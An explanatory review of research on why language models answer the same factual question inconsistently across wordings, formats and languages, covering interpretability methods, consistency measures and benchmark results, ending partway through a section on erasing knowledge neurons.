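# Inconsistent factual answers from language models and what they reveal about stored knowledge

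## How a language model recalls a fact, and how researchers look inside

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can reproduce many facts about the world, but a model may get a fact right when asked one way and wrong when the wording, question format or language changes. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from LLaMA2, an openly available model made by Meta. When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, LLaMA2 answers "Toronto", even though midway through the computation its layers pointed to the right answer, "Ottawa", in English.

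Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Canada, capital, Ottawa. The form of a question is its wording, format and language. A model's consistency is how often it gives equivalent answers to different forms of the same question, whether or not those answers are right. A flip is a change from a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse, when only the form of the question has changed.

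A case like Toronto has three possible explanations. Under separate storage, English and Chinese questions draw on different stored versions of the fact, and the Chinese version is faulty or missing. The right answer should then be absent from the middle layers when the question is in Chinese, and teaching the model the fact in English should do little to improve its Chinese answer. Under retrieval failure, the model has stored the fact, but the Chinese question does not retrieve it. The right answer should again be absent from the middle layers, but a hint or a few worked examples should recover it without further training. Under an output effect, the right answer forms inside the model, and may even be its most probable answer, but is lost during translation, formatting or the random sampling that many systems use to pick words. The right answer should then be visible in the middle layers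 or the final probabilities, and a correction late in the computation should be enough to fix the output. "Ottawa" in the middle layers looks like an output effect, but that is one question put to one model, and different explanations may hold for different facts.

### From the prompt to the answer

Most of what researchers know about normal recall comes from short English prompts with a one-word answer. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) uses "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". The researchers ran about 1,200 such prompts through each of two models, GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), and kept only those that the model completed correctly.

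The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two updates and adds them to the vector at each position:

vector after layer *n* = vector after layer *n* − 1 + attention update + MLP update

This running vector is the residual stream. The attention update brings in information from the same token or earlier ones in the prompt, and it is the only way information moves between tokens. The MLP update (for multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network) works on each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), says that attention routes information and MLPs do much of the retrieval of factual knowledge. The two roles are less distinct than this description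 suggests.

In the early layers, information about the subject builds up at its last token, here "Music". Geva and colleagues converted the vector at that position into the 50 words that matched it best, and measured what share of them appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half, well above the share at other positions. For "Iron Man", the words from GPT-2's vector included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Cancelling the early MLP updates at that position reduced the share by about 88 percent, whereas cancelling attention updates reduced it by less than 30 percent. The words are not a clean list of facts about the subject. Those for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

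The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last token, so in "Beats Music is owned by", information about both the subject, "Beats Music", and the relation, "is owned by", must reach the vector at "by". To find out when each arrives, Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to other tokens, a few layers at a time. Blocking its access to the tokens outside the subject cut the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45 percent. Blocking the subject tokens cut it by up to 60 percent, but at later layers, so the relation arrives first. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) observed the same step in a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B. With a prompt such as "The official religion in Thailand is", the word "religion" can become the leading candidate at the last token before "Buddhism" replaces it. At layer 16, the relation word led in 43.3 percent of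 English prompts, so the step is common but often not visible.

The last position now holds something like a query, and attention in the upper layers uses it to extract one attribute from the subject's vector. The right answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words that the subject's vector pointed to, but first in the attention update that reached the last token. Geva and colleagues saw this happen in at least one layer for 68.2 percent of GPT-2's prompts, so nearly a third of the correct answers came about without any attention update that visibly contained them. When they blocked the subject tokens, the share fell from 68.2 to 30.2 percent. MLP updates at the last token also produced the answer in 31.3 percent of cases.

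Some attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, also store links from subjects to answers in their parameters. Geva and colleagues found such a head in 30.2 percent of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3 percent in GPT-J. Recalling a fact in even one language and one wording can therefore depend on both early MLP layers and late attention heads, but this does not by itself mean that the model stores several copies of the fact.

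A final step, the unembedding, turns the vector at the last token into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The program takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. For a longer answer, it appends the token to the prompt and runs the model again.

Right and wrong candidates compete throughout recall. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of attention heads, describes "relation heads" that respond to the relation and hardly at all to the subject, and gives them as the reason incorrect answers of the right kind rank near the top. On a question about a capital, these heads would raise the scores of capitals in general. Toronto is not a national capital, so it more likely comes from the associations with Canada that build up at the subject, much as Bangkok did for Sukarno.

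Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested whether this account extends beyond GPT-2 and GPT-J. They studied 17 models, with 100 correctly answered prompts in each evaluation. They added noise to the subject of each prompt so that the model no longer answered correctly, then restored one component at a time to see which brought the answer back. Early MLP layers mattered most in GPT and LLaMA models, as expected, but early attention layers mattered most in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. A second test cut those attention layers out of the restored computation, which barely reduced the effect. The two tests agreed only after the researchers blocked the layers' output outright. So the location of a fact varies between model families, and the apparent location can vary with the test. The four models that the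 paper presents in detail have 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is very small by 2026 standards.

### Methods for looking inside

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods into those that observe a model's internal state and those that change it. Researchers can show that information is present by observing the state, but they have to change it to show that the model uses that information.

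The logit lens is an observational method that applies the unembedding early, to the vector at a middle layer, and lists the words the model would rank highest if the computation stopped there. Wang and colleagues found "Ottawa" this way. The list is approximate because a middle layer may represent information in a form that the unembedding doesn't suit, and later layers may overwrite the leading word. Barez and colleagues also describe a newer, related method, the Jacobian lens, which estimates how strongly a vector will promote each word in the output. Its readings in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 were most informative from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the layers.

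A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to predict some property, which need not correspond to a word. The property might be the correct answer to a question. A probe's success is evidence that the vectors contain the information, but a flexible probe can also succeed by learning accidental patterns, so careful studies train a comparison probe on random labels. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that on trials where the model had picked the wrong candidate, a probe on its last layer recovered the right one 73.9 percent of the time, 37 times the rate of chance.

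Activation patching copies internal activity from one run of the model into another. Lincroft and colleagues take "The Colosseum is in the city of", which the model completes with "Rome", and replace one vector with the vector at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The model then outputs "Paris". This shows that the model can use the copied vector, in the sense that the vector was enough to produce the new answer in this context. The logit lens, applied to the same vector, ranked "France" first and "Paris" third, so its top word would have been a poor guide to the vector's effect on the output.

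Ablation switches a component off by setting its output to zero or to some neutral value. Geva and colleagues used ablation when they blocked attention and cancelled updates. A large drop in performance shows that the model was using the component, provided that switching off random components of the same size does less damage. A small drop doesn't show that the component was unused, since the same information may reach the output by another route.

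A knowledge neuron is a single unit, usually in an MLP layer, that an attribution method identifies as responsible for the answer to a factual query. Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the network contributed to an output, and Barez and colleagues note that different methods can give substantially different results for the same input. Researchers therefore need an ablation or a similar test to check whether the model uses the neuron to produce the answer. Even if it does, whether the neuron stores the fact is disputed.

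Researchers add steering vectors to the residual stream to push the model's processing in a chosen direction. They often compute a steering vector by subtracting the model's average activity on one set of prompts from its average activity on another. Lu and colleagues computed the difference between translation requests and factual questions, then added it while the model answered factual questions in languages other than English. The model gave more correct answers. Such a result shows that the vector influences the output, but it may do so through a pathway the model does not normally use.

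Researchers have tested whether a model uses the information a probe detects by removing that information and checking whether the model's behaviour suffers, a method called amnesic probing. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that such work found a probe's success does not necessarily reflect how much the information matters to the task. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives a clear example from a model that processes sequences of brackets. Three quantities could be read from its internal activity: how deeply the brackets nest, how far apart they are, and which bracket is on top of the stack of open ones. Erasing depth or distance barely affected performance, but blocking the model's access to the top bracket ruined it.

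Failing to find information in a model is no more reliable as evidence than finding it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, patching certain middle-layer vectors changed the count even though probes found little information about it there. Tasks involving brackets and object counts are very different from recalling the capital of Canada, but the same caution applies to recall. If a probe or a logit lens does not find an answer, that does not prove that the fact is missing from the model.

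### Present, usable, and usable in every form

Three claims about a model's knowledge of a fact are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence. The weakest is that the information is somewhere in the model. A probe, a logit lens, or a correct answer to another question about the same fact can support this claim. A stronger claim is that the model can use the information to answer the question at hand. The evidence for this is a correct answer to that question, preferably a repeatable one, or an intervention that changes the answer. The strongest claim is that the model can use the fact to answer every form of the question. No single test can establish this claim, but it is false if the model reliably fails on even one form.

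Calling a fact "encoded" is a claim of intermediate strength. It means that the model can reproduce the fact under at least one favourable condition, for example in English or after a few worked examples. Studies choose different conditions, so a fact may count as encoded in one study but not in another, and the percentages they report are comparable only if those differences are taken into account.

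"Ottawa" appears in LLaMA2's middle layers while the model is processing a question it gets wrong, which supports the weakest claim. The logit lens can't show whether the remaining layers could have used the word. Lu and colleagues came closer to an answer for Llama-3.2-3B by testing translation separately. When they gave the model the English answer and asked it to translate, it was right 56.1 percent of the time. When the model had itself reached the right English answer partway through processing a factual question, its final answer was right only 39.56 percent of the time. The two figures cover different sets of items, so the comparison is rough. Lu and colleagues also found that the neurons active in the late layers only partly overlapped between the two tasks. This is consistent with the model having a workable way of translating that it often doesn't use when answering factual questions.

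## How often the same fact gets different answers

A model can look very inconsistent or barely inconsistent, depending on how researchers measure it. The table below gives one model's answers, invented for illustration, to questions about five capitals, each asked in three English wordings and in Chinese.

| Country and capital | English, original wording | English, rewording 1 | English, rewording 2 | Chinese |
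|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Ottawa | Ottawa | Ottawa | Ottawa | Toronto |
| Australia, Canberra | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney |
| Turkey, Ankara | Ankara | Istanbul | Istanbul | Ankara |
| Brazil, Brasília | Rio de Janeiro | Brasília | Brasília | Brasília |
| Kenya, Nairobi | Nairobi | Nairobi | Nairobi | Nairobi |

### Measures of consistency

Pairwise consistency is the share of pairs of wordings that produce the same answer. Three English wordings make three pairs for each country. The answers match in all three pairs for Canada, Australia and Kenya, but in only one pair each for Turkey and Brazil. The model's pairwise consistency is 11 out of 15, or 73 percent. Matching answers count even when they are wrong, as with Australia, where the model answers "Sydney" all three times.

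Each answer is scored as right or wrong. The mismatch rate is the share of questions for which the score with the original wording differs from the most common score across all wordings. Turkey and Brazil are mismatches, which gives a rate of 40 percent. Overall accuracy doesn't show these mismatches. It is 60 percent with each wording, or three of the five capitals, because the loss of Ankara and the gain of Brasília cancel out.

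To separate losses from gains, researchers compute the flip rate among questions that the model first answered correctly. The model first got three capitals right and loses one of them, Turkey's, when the most common result across wordings counts as its answer, so the flip rate is 33 percent. It also recovers one of the two capitals it first got wrong, for a recovery rate of 50 percent. The two rates have different denominators, so a higher recovery rate does not mean that the model gained more answers than it lost.

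The model names the right capital for four out of five countries with at least one English wording of the question, but for only two out of five with every English wording.

Studies usually compare languages by the overlap in correct answers. The model gets three capitals right in Chinese and three in the original English, but only those of Turkey and Kenya in both. It gets four right in at least one of the two languages, so the overlap is two out of four, or 50 percent. Some studies instead measure the share of correct answers in one language that are also correct in the other, which here is two out of three.

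Studies also differ in whether they count two different wrong answers as consistent. If the model had answered "Sydney" once and "Melbourne" once, its pairwise consistency would fall, but a measure based only on whether each answer is right or wrong would not change. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) uses the second kind of measure.

### Changes of wording

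*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, an early test of how wording affects models' answers. Its 328 sentence patterns cover 38 relations, and the patterns for each relation are paraphrases of one another, such as "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on". BERT and similar models, which learn to fill in missing words, completed each sentence by choosing from a list of possible answers for that relation. The researchers measured pairwise consistency on the 31 relations that allow only one right answer.

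The most consistent model, BERT-large, gave matching answers for 61.1 percent of pairs. It got 65.7 percent of the facts right with at least one wording, but only 29.5 percent with every wording. It was more consistent on facts it got right at least once (65.2 percent) than on facts it never got right (48.1 percent). As a baseline, Elazar and colleagues used a rule that always names the most common answer for a relation. Like the invented model that answers "Sydney", this rule was consistent but usually wrong, with 100 percent consistency and 23.1 percent accuracy.

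Some of the inconsistency ParaRel detects comes from the test itself, as Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) found in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*. For example, the data listed both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of the same console, and the possible birthplaces included Glasgow and Scotland, so two compatible answers could count as a contradiction. Some patterns also produced awkward English, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh", and the models performed worse on these.

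After removing the duplicate entries, Hagström and colleagues found that larger models were only slightly more consistent. LLaMA's consistency rose from 67 percent at 7 billion parameters to 71 percent at 65 billion. Atlas, a much smaller model that looks up passages in Wikipedia before it answers, reached 74 percent. Atlas was right 80 percent of the time with the original wording, but it was right with every wording for only 42 percent of facts.

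Models tested on ParaRel had to choose from a list, but in *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 13 newer models answered freely. They ranged from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The questions came from two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two mathematical ones, GSM8K and MATH-500. TruthfulQA focuses on questions likely to elicit common falsehoods.

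GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. The researchers discarded any that shared 80 percent or more of their words with the original, then used two automatic checks to remove those that changed the meaning. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 of the resulting pairs and agreed with the checks on 92 to 98 percent of them, depending on the benchmark. Every model always produced its most probable next token, so random sampling could not have caused a changed answer.

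Overall accuracy usually changed by less than 5 percentage points, and never by more than 7.3, but individual answers were much less stable. The median mismatch rate across the 13 models was 15.7 percent on SimpleQA and 16.5 percent on TruthfulQA, compared with 5.7 percent on GSM8K and 8.4 percent on MATH-500. The "more than 23%" in the paper's abstract refers to the highest rates, which were 23.3 percent for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on MATH-500 and 23.1 percent for the 1.7-billion version on TruthfulQA.

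The TruthfulQA case resembles the invented table. The model's accuracy was 16.9 percent both with the original wording and by majority vote across wordings. Under the majority vote, it lost about a third of its right answers and recovered 6.9 percent of the others. Each change affected about 5.7 percent of all questions, so together they explain only half of the 23.1 percent mismatch. The other half involves a third label, "not attempted", which Faghih and colleagues used on the factual benchmarks. In these cases, the model gave a wrong answer to one wording and declined to answer another. Nearly all of the 21.8 percent mismatch on SimpleQA, where the same model answered almost no questions correctly, was of this kind.

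The mismatch rate therefore overstates how often a model loses a fact it had right. The flip rates measure this better, and they also allow a fairer comparison with mathematics, where an answer could only be right or wrong.

| Model | Benchmark | Right with original wording | Mismatch rate | Right answers lost | Other answers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | 38.3% | 13.9% | 11.3% | 7.2% |
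| GPT-4.1 | TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 9.1% | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | GSM8K | 94.0% | 3.1% | 1.9% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | MATH-500 | 94.4% | 4.9% | 4.4% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | SimpleQA | 19.8% | 19.1% | 31.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | TruthfulQA | 56.6% | 16.4% | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o | GSM8K | 94.0% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o | MATH-500 | 79.2% | 9.7% | 6.1% | 23.3% |

Both models lost more of their right answers on SimpleQA than on any other benchmark. Some of GPT-4o's losses there are probably refusals rather than errors, since it left 55.8 percent of the questions unanswered in their original wording and 65.6 percent by majority vote. The high recovery rates on GSM8K are based on very few questions, because GPT-4.1 originally got only about 60 wrong. The mathematical results also bear less directly on stored knowledge. A model solves a GSM8K problem by working through the information in the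 question, so rewording can disrupt its reasoning without affecting its recall of any fact.

GPT-4.1 answered 49.2 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly with at least one wording and 25.0 percent with every wording. Faghih and colleagues treat the higher figure as an estimate of the model's stored knowledge because a correct free-form answer is very unlikely to be a guess. Their example is the capital of France, which a random guesser would have to pick from thousands of cities. But a model that encodes only that the city is large and French can guess from a short list, and each paraphrase gives it another chance. The 49.2 percent is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how many of these facts GPT-4.1 encodes.

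Even when the model has stored the fact, its changing answers don't show why it sometimes gets the fact wrong. Faghih and colleagues favour retrieval failure as the explanation, but separate storage would produce the same pattern of answers.

In one experiment, models wrote several paraphrases of a question before answering it, to see whether this would recover answers they had missed. On a subset of SimpleQA, the share of right answers rose in six of the seven models, but so did the share of wrong answers. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2 to 12.3 percent right and from 39.5 to 68.2 percent wrong because it left far fewer questions unanswered, and it got a smaller share of its attempted questions right than before. GPT-4.1 showed the most convincing improvement, with right answers up from 39.4 to 41.8 percent and wrong answers up by only 0.2 points. GPT-4o, the exception, answered fewer questions and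 gave fewer right and wrong answers. For most of these models, rephrasing mainly changed how often they answered, and there is little evidence that it improved recall.

Some models generate intermediate text, called thinking, before their final answer. Thinking had mixed effects on the mismatch rate. It lowered the rate for all six Qwen 3 models on TruthfulQA, in one case from 15.7 to 8.0 percent, but raised it for four of the six on SimpleQA. The rate for the largest of these, with 32 billion parameters, rose from 15.0 to 20.5 percent, mostly because the model switched between giving a wrong answer and giving none.

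These rates come from ordinary paraphrases. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find paraphrases that cause wrong answers. They rewarded it when a paraphrase led a small Qwen model to answer wrongly and another language model judged that the question's meaning was unchanged. They then tested the paraphrases on other models, using only questions that each model had first answered correctly.

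A single paraphrase made GPT-5 lose 9.9 percent of its right answers on SimpleQuestions, 8.3 percent on PopQA and 6.2 percent on TruthfulQA. DeepSeek-R1 lost between 38 and 50 percent. With five attempts per question, at least one paraphrase made GPT-5 lose its right answer on 26.0 percent of the SimpleQuestions items. GPT-5 was still clearly more stable than the other models in the study. These are worst-case rates, higher than an ordinary user would see, and some may be too high even as worst cases. The paraphrase generator was trained against an automatic judge, so it may have learned to change a question's meaning in ways the judge does not detect.

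### Changes of format

Changing a question from multiple choice to open-ended alters the task as well as the wording, because the prompt no longer contains the right answer and the model is much less likely to guess it. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared four formats on the same 11,842 exam questions from six English and Chinese benchmarks: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and open question. Each question had three wordings per format, and a model had to answer at least two of them correctly to be counted as solving the question in that format.

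The main model, GLM4-9B, has about 9 billion parameters. It solved 76.7 percent of the items in at least one format but only 12.1 percent in all four. The last column below follows from that 12.1 percent and the model's score in each format.

| Format | Items solved | Of these, missed in at least one other format |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | 62.6% | 81% |
| Multiple choice | 47.7% | 75% |
| Open question | 26.6% | 55% |
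| Fill in the blank | 24.8% | 51% |

Some items are answered correctly only as multiple choice, and others only as open questions. Of the items that GLM4-9B solved as multiple choice, it missed between 44 and 75 percent as open questions. A narrower range can't be calculated from the overall scores. Of the items it solved as open questions, it missed at most 55 percent as multiple choice.

A simple calculation indicates how much of this could be guessing. Suppose that GLM4-9B knows exactly the 26.6 percent of items that it solves as open questions, and guesses on the remaining 73.4 percent. Its expected score on true-or-false questions is then

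26.6 + 73.4 × 0.5 = 63.3 percent,

which is very close to the actual 62.6 percent. With four options, its expected score on multiple choice is

26.6 + 73.4 × 0.25 = 45.0 percent,

compared with an actual 47.7 percent. The same assumption predicts that the model would solve 72.5 percent of items in at least one format, not far short of the actual 76.7 percent. So guessing could account for nearly all of the advantage that the closed formats have over the open one, and a model's success in "at least one format" says little about what it knows when one of the formats is true or false.

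The multiple-choice estimate assumes that the model sticks to the same guess across all three wordings. If it guessed afresh each time, it would get two out of three right on only 16 percent of the items it didn't know, and its expected score would be about 38 percent. The remaining 10 points would then have to come from something better than blind guessing, such as ruling out implausible options or recognising an answer that the model cannot produce unaided.

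GLM4-9B solved 26.6 percent of the items as open questions, but it solved fewer than half of those in all four formats. Guessing does not explain these failures. If the model really knew the answers, it should have solved the items in the easier formats too. Flawed rewrites may explain some of the failures, since human annotators judged that only 91.7 percent of a sample of rewrites kept the original answer. Many of the exam questions also require reasoning as well as recall. But there are so many failures that flawed rewrites probably do not explain them all, so a correct open answer is not good evidence that the model will recognise the same answer in a list.

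Larger models did better. GLM4-32B solved 26.0 percent of the items in all four formats, and Llama-3.1-70B solved 15.3 percent, compared with 6.7 percent for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. All of these models are well behind the leading systems of 2026, so the gap in those systems may be quite different.

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) argue in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* that choosing an answer and producing one are separate skills. They add that models can use accidental clues in the options to beat random guessing without knowing the answer. When this happens, the calculation above would underestimate how many correct multiple-choice answers involve no knowledge of the fact. Among other changes, they suggest deducting marks for wrong answers and letting the model decline to answer.

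Another way to reduce the effect of guessing on true-or-false questions is to ask them in pairs. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length, Problem Types* (2025) turns each multiple-choice item into one true statement and one false one. For the capital of France, the model must accept "Paris" and reject "Berlin". A model that guesses on both passes a quarter of the time, the same as guessing among four options, so differences between the two formats are easier to interpret.

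### Changes of language

Early multilingual studies usually translated English questions into other languages and compared the answers. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, used a measure that compares how a model ranks the possible answers in two languages, not only its first choice in each. The measure can therefore detect partial agreement, as when a model ranks Ottawa first and Toronto second in English but reverses them in Chinese. Like pairwise consistency, it does not depend on whether the first choice is right.

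Translated questions are a limited test of how models store facts. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model may have read a well-known fact many times in each language. It could then give matching answers because it had learned the fact separately in each one, so high consistency on famous facts doesn't show that the model shares knowledge between languages.

ECLeKTic avoids this problem by asking about facts that are likely to appear mainly in one language in a model's training data. Goldman and colleagues looked for Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, such as the German article on Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. They had Google's Gemini write questions from these articles, asked human annotators to check them, and translated the 384 that remained into the other 11 languages. A model is less likely to have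 been trained repeatedly on a fact in a language that has no article about it, though some exposure is still possible.

The main score is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in both the source language, where the article exists, and the target language. The transfer score is the share of questions answered correctly in the source language that the model also answers correctly in the target language. Dividing the main score by the transfer score gives the share answered correctly in the source language, shown in the last column below.

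| Model | Right in both languages | Transfer score | Right in source language (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.6% | 62.3% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 60.8% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 40.3% | 22% |
| Mistral Nemo | 7.1% | 38.9% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8% | 23.5% | 12% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 1.6% | 17.2% | 9% |

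The four leading models of the time lost 33 to 39 percent of their correct answers when the language changed. The smaller models lost 60 percent or more, and they had answered far fewer questions correctly in the first place. All eight models date from early 2025 or before, so newer systems may do better.

Goldman and colleagues tested seven versions of Qwen 2.5 and found that the transfer score rose quickly with model size up to 14 billion parameters, then gained only about 7 points as the model grew more than five times larger. The main score kept improving because larger versions knew more facts in the source language.

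The results varied greatly between pairs of languages. Gemini 2.0 Pro's worst pair was Portuguese to Japanese, where only 23.5 percent of its correct answers in Portuguese were also correct in Japanese. Its best was German to Indonesian, at 100 percent, though the German set has only 16 questions. Facts transferred much better between languages that share a script. Indonesian is not closely related to German, French or Italian, but it also uses the Latin alphabet, and facts transferred between it and those languages about as well as they did among the three. Japanese facts also transferred better to Chinese, which shares many characters with Japanese, than to other languages.

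Facts from Hindi sources carried over to other languages 78.6 percent of the time on average, but facts from other languages carried over to Hindi only 59.6 percent of the time. A single store that every language could use equally well would not by itself produce this difference. The cause could be separate storage, difficulty retrieving facts from a Hindi question, or difficulty writing the answer in Hindi.

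The questions are all about local matters, since the annotators removed general knowledge such as scientific facts, so the losses may not be typical of facts like national capitals. Still, obscurity does not seem to be the main cause. Goldman and colleagues built a second set of 964 questions from the most viewed articles in each language's Wikipedia, and asked each question only in languages that had no article on the topic. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was 67.8 percent, barely higher than on the original set.

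They then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash progressively stronger hints. Telling it to use what it knew from other languages raised the transfer score only from 62.3 to 64.4 percent, within the margin of error. Naming the source language raised it to 70.0 percent, and adding the title of the original article raised it to 75.8 percent. With hints, the model could therefore produce some of the missing facts, as retrieval failure predicts. But a title can give away part of the answer, and the scores imply that the hints also raised the model's share of right answers in the source language, from about 55 to 63 percent.

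When the prompt included the relevant passage in its original language, the model answered correctly in both languages 94.3 percent of the time. It could evidently read a German passage and answer a Japanese question about it. Goldman and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is reaching the knowledge from another language, not processing it once it is available. A general inability to translate is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures. However, a model that translates well from a passage in its prompt may still fail to translate an answer it recalled internally, as Llama-3.2-3B sometimes did. The result is also consistent with either retrieval failure or separate storage.

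## The view that a fact is stored in several separate places

A model trained on the German Wikipedia article about the voice actor Tobias Meister learns to predict his name from German words, but nothing in the training requires it to be able to use that fact to answer a question in Japanese. On the separate-storage view, models learn many facts this way. A model may learn a fact together with the wording, format and language of the training text, then learn it again from a different kind of text, and the two versions may disagree. For example, a model could learn from English text that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, but associate the Chinese word for "capital" with Toronto because its Chinese training text mentions Toronto more often.

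If this view is right, different forms of a question should depend on different parts of the model, so damaging the parts used for one form should not affect answers to the others. Researchers have tried this test with reworded English questions. They have also trained small models from scratch on two invented languages to test whether a model taught a fact in one form can recall it in another.

### Neurons behind different wordings

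Many researchers have assumed that a few MLP neurons store each fact, so every paraphrase of a question about that fact should lead to the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Knowledge Localization* on GPT-2 and two Meta models, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b. They used paraphrases from ParaRel covering 27,610 facts and 36 relations.

The researchers began by searching for the knowledge neurons behind each paraphrase. Their main method takes one neuron at a time, sets its activation to zero, and raises it to its actual value in 20 steps. Each step gives an estimate of how much a small further increase would change the probability of the correct answer. The neuron's score is then

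score = actual activation × average effect over the 20 steps.

A neuron that scores above a cut-off counts as a knowledge neuron for that paraphrase. Chen and colleagues repeated the search with two other attribution methods, but all three are versions of a technique called integrated gradients, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be.

The next step was to measure how far the neurons for different paraphrases overlap:

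overlap = neurons found for at least two paraphrases ÷ neurons found for at least one.

Suppose that a search finds these neurons for three questions about Canada (the numbers are invented):

| Paraphrase | Knowledge neurons |
|---|---|
| The capital of Canada is | 1, 2, 3 |
| Canada's capital city is | 1, 2, 4 |
| Canada has its capital in | 1, 5, 6 |

Two of the six neurons, 1 and 2, appear more than once, so the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. A stricter formula would count only neurons that appear for every paraphrase, giving 1/6, or 0.17. Chen and colleagues chose the looser formula so that a few search errors would not make a fact look more scattered than it is.

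They classed a fact as "consistent knowledge" if its overlap was above 0.1 and as "inconsistent knowledge" if it was below. Because these labels describe neurons, and a model may give the same answer to every paraphrase even when the neurons differ, "high-overlap" and "low-overlap" are clearer names.

| Model | Low-overlap facts, range across methods | Low-overlap by all three methods | Mean overlap of low-overlap facts | Mean overlap of high-overlap facts |
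|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44–47% | 42% | 0.03 | 0.21–0.25 |
| LLaMA2-7b | 60–61% | 55% | 0.04 | 0.20–0.21 |
| LLaMA3-8b | 82–85% | 77% | 0.03 | 0.16–0.19 |

In LLaMA3-8b, all three methods put 77 percent of facts in the low-overlap group. This share depends on the threshold, and one more shared neuron can move a fact across it. If each of three paraphrases has ten knowledge neurons, and two neurons appear in two sets each, the overlap is 2/28, or 0.07, and the fact is low-overlap. With three such neurons, the overlap is 3/27, or 0.11, and the fact is high-overlap. Chen and colleagues also used an algorithm to choose the threshold that most cleanly divided the scores into two groups. For LLaMA3-8b, this threshold was lower than the original, at about 0.08, and reduced the low-overlap share from 77 to 70 percent. For LLaMA2-7b, it was higher, at 0.17, and raised the share from 55 to 70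 percent.

The algorithm would have divided the facts into two groups even if the scores ran smoothly from low to high, so the division is not itself a finding. The highly significant difference in overlap that the researchers report between the groups is not a finding either, because they had sorted the facts by overlap.

Overlap is low nearly everywhere, and this main result depends less on the threshold. Even among LLaMA3-8b's high-overlap facts, more than 80 percent of the neurons appeared for only one paraphrase. Weighted by group size, the mean overlap across the two groups is about 0.13 for GPT-2, 0.11 for LLaMA2-7b and 0.05 for LLaMA3-8b. Hardly any fact fits the assumption that the same few neurons store it for every wording.

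But Chen and colleagues do not report how often the models' answers changed between paraphrases, so their results do not link low overlap to wrong or contradictory answers. In other research, larger models in the original LLaMA family were slightly more consistent on ParaRel than smaller ones, whereas overlap was lowest in the newest and largest of Chen and colleagues' three models. This gives some reason to doubt that low overlap and inconsistency are closely linked. The dispute over whether knowledge neurons store facts at all also applies here, since these neurons may only help to process a particular wording.

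### Erasing the neurons for one wording

Erasure is a more direct test. Chen and colleagues set the weights of one paraphrase's knowledge neurons to zero, then asked the model that paraphrase, the other paraphrases and some unrelated questions. If those neurons held the model's only copy of the fact, the model should get every paraphrase wrong. If they held a copy used only for that wording, the model should get that wording wrong but still answer the others correctly.

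| Model | Facts | Same wording fails | Other wordings fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | High-overlap | 55% | 47% |
| GPT-2 | Low-overlap | 50% | 9% |
| LLaMA2-7b | High-overlap | 33% | 34% |
| LLaMA2-7b | Low-overlap | 36% | 11% |
| LLaMA3-8b | High-overlap | 28% | 30% |
| LLaMA3-8b | Low-overlap | 34% | 4% |

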